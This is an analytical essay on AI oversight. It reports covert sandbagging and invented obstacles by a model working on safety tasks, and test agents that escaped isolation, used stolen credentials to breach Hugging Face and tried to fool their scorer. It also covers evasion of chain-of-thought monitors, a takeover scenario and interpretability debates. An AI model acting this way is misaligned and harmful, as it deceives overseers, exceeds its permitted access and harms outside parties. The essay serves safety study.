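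A model's ability to control its written reasoning is a warning sign, but it does not measure how much oversight has been lost. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on what the model had to control and on the test of monitorability.

The *Safety overview* says that its findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed inside innocent-looking text, which supports the argument from necessity. The danger may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning, but there are now many more of these. The system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a human,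 may have grown about tenfold.

The system card also shows a decline in ordinary tests, where nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. The gap with Sol narrowed when Astra wrote more, but persisted in two tests. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to the opinion. Astra's final answers in this test nevertheless acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. The emphasis on adversarial tests in the *Safety overview* is therefore somewhat too reassuring.

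A later finding shows how the decline could matter in practice. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on AI safety. The researchers then gave it matched programming tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as capabilities research. In most of the original sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned.

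One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, says they have no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. He may well be right, but he is inferring this from Astra's behaviour, and reading the chain of thought was supposed to make such guesswork unnecessary.

OpenAI now says its primary protection is alignment, meaning that the model does not try to misbehave. As a further layer, it monitors Astra whenever it is used with tools, and these monitors see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. It is also investigating confessions and monitors that read internal activity. Actions reveal a good deal, and Astra scored higher than Sol when monitors saw only actions. But actions are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, because deliberate failure can look just like inability.

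OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol depends partly on monitoring. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. If the two models actually misbehaved equally often, the monitor was less than half as good at catching Astra. Weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many serious violations are visible in a model's actions. But a model that had become harder to monitor would also be flagged less often, so the figures can't fully make up for the loss of monitorability.

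OpenAI says it will not accept further decline past a certain limit without new ways to show that a model stays aligned in unfamiliar situations, and it has promised to explain its approach later. The trend has already continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's statement that the next version of Astra is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

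### Whether future models will reason in readable text

In September, Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing each token. Looping increases $L$ in the earlier formula. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

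*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's reply that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If this is right, looping has not changed much so far. Doubling $L$ from 100 to 200 in the earlier example would reduce the minimum for a 1,000-step plan from nine tokens to four, and real chains of thought are far longer than either. But at 1,000 steps per token, the model would not have to write anything. Some looped designs could also let early steps on one token use the results of late steps on previous tokens. Long reasoning could then bypass the text, even if the depth per token stayed modest.

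OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's greater control over its reasoning did not come from its architecture. But Inc. Russia's second-hand account of a later OpenAI study lists architecture among the causes of the wider loss of transparency since GPT-5, along with greater ability, training methods and the wish to save computation. Both claims could be true, because a model may write less without having more control over what it writes.

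The wish to save computation may be the hardest of these causes to remove, because a company that accepts the monitorability tax has to compete with others that don't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who studies the future of AI, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. People on both sides of the dispute over Astra had signed the same position paper fourteen months earlier (TNW, 2026).

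Relations have since worsened. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about monitorability, including Korbak and Balesni, the position paper's two lead authors. OpenAI says that the researchers mishandled sensitive information and that their dismissal was unrelated to their raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account.

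A standard could limit how many steps a model may take before it writes a token. That would restrict looping, but models can also learn to do more in the same number of steps. Pachocki reports that better initial training is making models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, so a standard would also have to test what each new model can do without written reasoning.

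## The reasoning records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Written reasoning can also help people find out why something went wrong. A large test of this came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

### The attack

On 7 July, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent got software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to have no contact with each other or the open internet.

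Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not lead to the flag. Agents that got stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that they could use a shared system for installing software to leave each other messages and reach the internet. According to a technical report by OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

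Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They used login credentials they had found exposed online to get into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved, and made this public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

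OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the records. Two were METR employees, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on site over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' raw chains of thought. They also had a record of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

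On their second visit, the investigators still had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. An explanation based on transcripts chosen by the company under investigation could misrepresent the overall activity even if it described each transcript accurately.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check whether any transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They identified a likely author for 99.

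### What the agents were after

In July, most people thought the agents had broken in to steal the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave this as their goal and reported Hugging Face's finding that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed the same goal. The guess was reasonable because the agents had downloaded private datasets that might contain solutions.

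However, the agents' reasoning and messages showed that they already had a way to get the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they hoped Hugging Face held records that would help.

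In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. The attack therefore resulted partly from a mistaken belief, which investigators could hardly have discovered from the break-in alone.

The agents' behaviour suggests that they acted on this belief and didn't only write about it. Some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task, because the scorer might see it in their transcripts and disqualify them. This precaution would have been pointless if they had only wanted the answers.

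The investigators also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that had joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason the attackers gave.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
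| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figure of 97 is not decisive, because at least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two tags, so most were also interested in solutions or other agents' records. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the AI readers chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels closely and say that the two motives were often hard to separate. The new account is probably right about the group as a whole but may be wrong about a large minority. OpenAI's report, published on the same day, still says that the agents were looking for solutions online.

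Better protection for the answers might have stopped the agents if they wanted the answers, but it would have achieved little if they already had them and wanted to deceive whatever was checking their work. The second motive is also more worrying for loss of control, because developers increasingly rely on automated checks to oversee their models.

### Knowing that it was out of scope

The reasoning records also suggest that the agents did not think the attack was part of the test. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended. They found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was allowed. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

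A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. One agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would manipulate a real person.

But such scruples rarely had much effect on what the agents did. A scan of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. One of them reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

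The agents described violations in plain English and usually committed them anyway. A statement like "this is out of scope" therefore gives anyone monitoring an agent an excellent warning, but little reason to expect the agent to stop.

### Using one AI system to explain another

Nobody could read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol, so the explanation of the incident came partly from a model that had taken part in it.

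Wijk and colleagues describe the problems this caused. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

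These could all be ordinary mistakes. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have caught it if it had.

This uncertainty affects some findings more than others. If Sol reports that an agent wrote a certain sentence, a person can look it up. The central claim about the scorer is fairly safe because people can read the messages it appears in. But a finding that agents almost never tried to deceive humans depends on Sol having looked properly and reported everything it saw.

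Spot checks only partly solve this, because they are likely to miss a few selective errors. If Sol has misdescribed 5% of the 1,300 transcripts at random, a person who carefully rereads 50 of them has about a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If Sol has misdescribed only the five most incriminating, the chance is about 18%. Also using a model from a different developer would help, as would mixing in transcripts with known misbehaviour and measuring how much of it Sol reports.

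Agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the investigators had a different version of the records.

### What a full investigation would need

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. This was sensible containment, but it prevented the investigators from questioning the model or running it again.

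The explanation has a serious gap because the investigators had no access to the model. With access, they could have repeated the test with one change, such as telling the agents that nobody would check their transcripts, and seen whether the agents still attacked outside systems. They know a lot about what the agents wrote before acting, but they have no experiment to confirm that the reasons the agents gave caused their actions.

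They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that companies systematically log such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, under what conditions, how their reasoning developed, and whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause by checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedies would address it.

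METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also find out what happens when a model trains without certain parts of the data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but argues that such investigations should be routine because the attack was not isolated. In May, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

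The Hugging Face investigators got transcripts and interviews with OpenAI staff, but not the main model or its training data. OpenAI filled some of this gap by searching the reasoning from earlier training runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the main model. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to read it, copied it and received a reward. Agents had also been leaving each other notes during training since May.

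Training plausibly rewarded such workarounds and so made them more frequent. But a rising trend is not enough to identify which rewards caused it, and Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account.

OpenAI also had some control over what the investigators could publish. It could remove confidential information, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they indicate otherwise. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

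### Why the agents left their reasoning undisguised

The agents tried hard to mislead the scorer about their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning. This is odd, because a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. A scan for agents that planned to manipulate their own chains of thought to fool the scorer found none.

Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. The main model may have learned to ignore the chance that graders would read its reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. Or the agents may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how such scorers work.

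If the first explanation is right, the incident is good practical evidence for hiding the reasoning from graders. These agents were capable and had a strong incentive to deceive a grader, yet they still wrote down their plans.

These records are much weaker evidence about how agents would behave if they expected someone to read their reasoning. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely wrote about evading people. Later models may expect people to read their reasoning, because the investigation is now public and could end up in their training data. The scan also might have missed an agent that disguised its reasoning well, though it could detect one that openly planned to do so.

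More capable systems may also be better at disguising their reasoning. The main model was about the same size as Sol, whereas GPT-6 Astra has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Training could make this worse, since OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for incriminating thoughts taught it to hide them. After the attack, the company said it would monitor reasoning throughout the training of its frontier models and make more use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour. Its plan does not specify whether those reward models will have access to the reasoning. If they do, even indirectly, future agents may not leave such a clear record.

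### Who was reading at the time

When the agents wrote this reasoning, OpenAI had no system that would have caught it. OpenAI says that its monitoring of chains of thought had focused on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research runs like this one. It claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first data leaked from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July, nine days before the one that prompted OpenAI's investigation. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive such an alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so a day's warning would have given them ample time to pause the run before the breach.

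This claim deserves some caution because OpenAI had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour in hindsight, and a monitor shaped by one incident may do worse on the next. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written before the August reports, Küsters argues that monitoring chains of thought offers little practical protection, because a monitor that can detect something in one transcript may not raise useful alarms across millions. If a monitor read a million transcripts a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would keep about 21 people busy around the clock.

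But Küsters' argument works less well for an attack like this one, in which many agents leave similar evidence. Within six hours of the first message, 76 agents had posted on the main board. A monitor with a 5% chance of catching each agent would have had about a 98% chance of catching at least one, if those chances were independent. An agent working alone would be much harder to catch.

OpenAI had also received warnings that did not come from reading the agents' reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff decided that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an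 outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the system offline, fixed some of its weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

On 27 June, people had a true and understandable account of what the agents were doing, in time to prevent the attack, but did not act on it. Reading the agents' reasoning might have changed their minds, because an agent that writes that it is breaking the rules is harder to dismiss. But staff who were used to agents cheating on tests might have dismissed the reasoning too.

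OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that they should have triggered one, which is fair, at least for the June alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since been scrutinising agents' reasoning, tools and actions much more closely.

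### A warning shot or an outlier

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, writes that the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins with agents taking over the AI company itself. She is comparing the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers.

She expects frontier agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company within about six months. Such agents could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could take control of its research and eventually exploit governments' dependence on the same systems. She stresses that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and she is not sure there will be another warning this clear.

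OpenAI's report is more sceptical, describing the attack as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" caused by an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled agents. In tests after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and tools that OpenAI uses in its products.

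The transcripts partly support this. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators do not report finding any plan to survive or gain power beyond the test. Cotra's "more than halfway" is an intuition about how much worse things have become. Going from cheating on a test to running a secret operation for months would require different goals as well as greater ability.

But the incident was less exceptional than "outlier" suggests, and OpenAI itself has called it a "warning shot". More than a fifth of the tasks in this test had never had a solution, and agents had been using improvised message boards since May. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

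Researchers could test the two readings by running the main model again in strict isolation, on tasks that it can solve and without a message board. If it stopped trying to break out, the unusual circumstances would explain much of what happened. Further attempts would support Cotra's concern.

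## Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability and the case against relying on it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down what they were doing. Later models may not, and developers would then need another way to learn what a model is planning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers should look inside the model, and he set Anthropic a 2027 goal for interpretability.

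### Amodei's argument

Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to the fact that nobody knows in any detail why models do what they do. Developers can't rule out misaligned behaviour because they can't predict it from a model's internals. They can't be sure they have blocked every jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training) because they can only discover one by trying it. They also can't settle how serious these dangers are. Some people find the theoretical arguments about power-seeking AI compelling and others find them laughable, and neither side has had the evidence to persuade the other.

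Ordinary testing can reveal many faults, but deception is harder to detect because a deceptive model controls what the testers see. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be very likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after prescribing a drug.

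He wrote that he would bet strongly on such a scan arriving within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. To close this gap, he called for more interpretability research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He hoped the controls would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

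Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is at least three years earlier than Amodei's forecast for the full scan, so the goal was either less demanding than the scan or always going to be hard to meet. The wording allows both readings. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and "most" depends on how one counts. Suppose a model has 95 ordinary faults and five that could lead to catastrophe. A method that found 90 of the ordinary faults and none of the potentially catastrophic ones would have detected 90% of the model's problems.

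### Progress by late 2026

On the evidence available in October 2026, Anthropic has not reached the goal. Its tools have revealed cases where models suspected they were being tested but did not say so. However, AI agents that rely on such tools still fail most audits for planted goals, and Anthropic's first review of Mythos Preview missed the cover-ups. In 2025, Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet contained a billion, Anthropic had found about 3% of them.

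*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, concludes that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. It calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested". It also warns against reporting that a model has no deception circuit when the search covered only 30% of the computation. Even if the search missed nothing in that 30%, finding no circuit would lower a 10% chance of a hidden goal only to about 7%.

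Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception in truly real-world settings because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. Since then, people have caught models covering up rule-breaking in actual use, mostly by reading what the models wrote and checking what they did. These cases make the danger more credible, but they weaken the claim that only interpretability could provide evidence of deception.

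### Doing the same jobs without looking inside

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk and argued that other methods would work better in almost every case. Researchers find jailbreaks by trying prompts, for example. They noticed sudden jumps in models' abilities by testing the models, and interpretability explained the jumps only afterwards. Segerie expected that if a company ever discovered deception in one of its models, it would do so mainly through ordinary prompting.

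Segerie also doubted that searching a model for dangerous features could work even in principle. A feature that responds to guns doesn't show whether a model is dangerous or just good at recognising guns. A dangerous model may also have no plan for researchers to find. Segerie quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has never planned what it would do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may never have considered doing so, but may still take the chance when it comes.

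This is a serious problem for any scan that looks at a model at rest. Testers can get round it by staging the opportunity, but then the model may recognise the test. Interpretability has already helped with exactly this difficulty. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recounts how Anthropic's existing alignment tests found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become so good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers responded with a method called steering. In its simplest form, they would average the model's internal activity over prompts that look like tests and over prompts that don't, and subtract some multiple of the difference while the model runs:

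$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the model's activity and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With its evaluation awareness partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

This is the best answer so far to Segerie's claim that other methods always do better, because the other method had stopped working, though a model steered in this way may not behave as it would in real use. Two of his other points are now out of date. He wrote that nobody was known to have used interpretability on a leading model in production, but Anthropic has since made examining a model's internals part of its releases. He also wrote that nobody had learned much that was new by examining a network's internals, but grandmasters have since learned chess ideas that researchers found inside AlphaZero.

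Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that Segerie was judging basic science by the wrong standard. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people knew what it was. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that such understanding is how developers would come to build safe systems by design. He accepted that too many junior researchers were probably working on it. (At one training programme in 2023, all but two of the 16 research projects concerned interpretability.)

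Ngo's reply is a good reason to fund the research, but it gives little support to a plan that needs results by a particular year. The uses of electricity were worth waiting for because nothing terrible would happen if they came late.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wrote the list that Segerie attacked. In 2025, Nanda wrote that he had once seen interpretability as the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards but no longer did. He argued that people rightly point out that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour, but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools make errors, and to show that a model contains no deception, researchers would have to know that they had overlooked nothing. Without a breakthrough, he expects neither interpretability nor testing a model's behaviour to be highly reliable against a superintelligent system. He suggests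 that "highly reliable" means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

Nanda would therefore combine many imperfect checks. Developers could read the chain of thought, edit it so that the model believes it has ruled out being tested, set traps, and question many copies of the model, which can't coordinate their stories. Interpretability would add another check, whose errors probably differ from the others'.

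One participant replied to Nanda that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. Nanda answered that an explanation can contain things researchers haven't noticed, for instance in the exact strengths of features. Another participant pointed out that 99.9% was far off, since the best explanations at the time covered perhaps 20% to 50% of what was happening in the tiny parts of a model they addressed.

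A more modest target may still be useful. In a summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda, the podcaster Rob Wiblin writes that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. That means noticing about 81% of the concepts in use. If a harmful plan involved five concepts and the misses were independent, a monitor would notice all five only about 35% of the time, but it would almost always notice at least one. That could be enough to prompt a closer look, though not to understand the plan. But the misses may not be independent, and a model under pressure to avoid detection may come to rely on the concepts that monitors miss.

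### Explaining a terabyte

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake about what neural networks are, because complex systems rarely reduce to mechanisms that people can follow. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and a driver often can't explain why she chose one parking space over another, because too many small influences affected the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of a leading model, whose parameters take up terabytes, into a paragraph, since behaviour that simple wouldn't have required such a large model.

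They also think the field's record is poor. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to perform a particular task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts performed worse, so the explanation was at best partial. In later work at DeepMind, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

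Researchers should aim for an explanation much longer than a paragraph, though. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, estimated how long a nearly complete explanation would be. He guessed that human concepts could shorten the description of a model by a factor of at most 1,000. For a model with a trillion parameters, this leaves at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Nobody could read all of it, but people could search it, as an engineer can look up how an aircraft's brakes work without knowing the whole aircraft. Greenblatt didn't think researchers were anywhere near producing such a document.

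*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, suggests that most of those pages may be unnecessary. An engineer can tell whether a bridge will stand without studying the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect the structure only through a few large-scale properties, such as strain and heat. If neural networks also have separate levels, deception would probably belong to a high one, and only a handful of high-level behaviours might be active at each word. Monitors could then check for deception without tracing everything at the lower levels. The reply presents this as plausible but doesn't claim that it is more likely than not.

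Hendrycks and Hiscott are closer to Anthropic's approach than their title suggests. They object mainly to working upwards from small parts. They recommend "representation engineering", which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Anthropic did much the same with Sonnet 4.5.

Their argument that a short explanation leaves out exceptions is stronger. Much of a model's size may go into handling unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and catastrophic behaviour could well be such a case. But this counts against their alternative too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that steering patterns derived from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, with no sign that they have failed.

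### After someone finds the plan

In 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even successful detection would leave the main problem unsolved, because researchers could know that a moderately capable system was planning to kill people without knowing how to build a more capable system that had no such plan.

Amodei's answer would be to treat the model and scan it again. Suppose that each round of retraining has a 50% chance of removing a hidden goal, a 10% chance of changing it so that the scan no longer detects it, and a 40% chance of having no effect. A company that keeps retraining until the scan is clean will end up with a hidden goal one time in six. In general,

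$$P(\text{goal remains} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{k}{r + k},$$

where $r$ is the chance that a round removes the goal and $k$ is the chance that it only hides it. The real chance could be much higher if the company used the scan as a training signal, which Yudkowsky also warned against.

An explanation can improve these odds if it reveals where the goal came from. If a company can trace a problem to particular training data, it can train a new version without that data, rather than adjusting the old one until the problem no longer shows. It may also be able to act sooner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work in which internal features sometimes revealed that a model was becoming misaligned before tests of its behaviour did. Yudkowsky is right that detecting a problem does not fix it, but detection can help engineers find a fix. It is less clear whether they could do this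 for a system much more capable than they are.

Success might also make AI more dangerous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who supports interpretability research, warned in 2023 that understanding models well enough to make them safer could also help people build more capable ones. He advised researchers to keep such insights private. He accepted that publishing them could in principle improve humanity's chances even if it also brought powerful AI sooner, but he doubted that it would improve them in practice.

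There was only a little evidence of this effect at the time. Segerie noted that work on a mechanism for copying patterns from earlier in a text had inspired better model designs, and that a method resembling an interpretability tool had made models run faster. Another researcher, Peter Barnett, had seen only two papers in which interpretability had led to more capable language models. But Amodei gives Soares some support in his essay, where he says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage and tells competitors who dislike this to invest in it too.

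Secrecy would have a serious drawback, because outsiders can't check a safety claim if the method behind it is private. A reasonable compromise is to publish methods for checking models by default and withhold the rare finding that would mainly help someone build a more powerful system or attack an existing one.

### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

In light of these disputes, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites the Sonnet 4.5 case, in which simple steering worked better than complicated methods.

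The team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal it can't yet test. The audit of a planted objective is one example. A proxy task is good if success at it would change a researcher's mind about whether the real goal is closer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and design new ones only when those fail.

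The team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity for a given number of active features, and improved the scores. But the autoencoders still made errors, and the team didn't know whether a better score made them good enough for any particular purpose. It learned more from proxy tasks. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better, and this turned out to be largely false.

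Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, defended the ambitious programme. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises his argument that only a full account of a model's computation can rule out a hidden failure. He agrees that researchers need measurements, but wants them to measure understanding itself, starting with loose standards and tightening them as methods improve. One standard is that a circuit should be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers disable everything else.

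Both tests matter because networks often have redundant circuits. Suppose two circuits can each make a model lie. If a researcher keeps only the first, the model still lies, so the circuit passes the test of sufficiency and she may think she has found the cause. But if she then removes that circuit, the second one still makes the model lie.

The ambitious programme is far from its goal. In 2023, one team published an account of the algorithm that small networks had learned for combining elements of mathematical groups, a task with exact rules. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Such corrections are normal in a healthy science, but if networks this simple took three attempts, a full account of a frontier model by 2027 is very unlikely. Gao himself acknowledges that today's tools fall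 far short.

The pragmatic programme has its own critics. Ngo thinks that asking how research will pay off within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, and says that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that don't require the extra work of looking inside a model, so the methods that survive are the ones that improved the score, which may not be the ones that produced understanding. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

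That choice is too stark, because the researchers who suppressed Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness both improved a test and learned something about the model. But the danger behind the criticism is real. Simple prompting does well when a model answers honestly or lies badly, and most of today's proxy tasks use such models. A method that helps only against expert liars would keep losing to prompting until such a model appeared. The remedy is to test methods on the best liars researchers can train. *AuditBench* partly did this, using models trained hard to conceal their habits, and tools that used the models' internals still gave little help. For now, the evidence favours the pragmatists' doubts about current tools.

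The pragmatic approach is enough to show that a model has a problem, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, but showing that a model has no dangerous problems would require something like the complete account that Gao wants.

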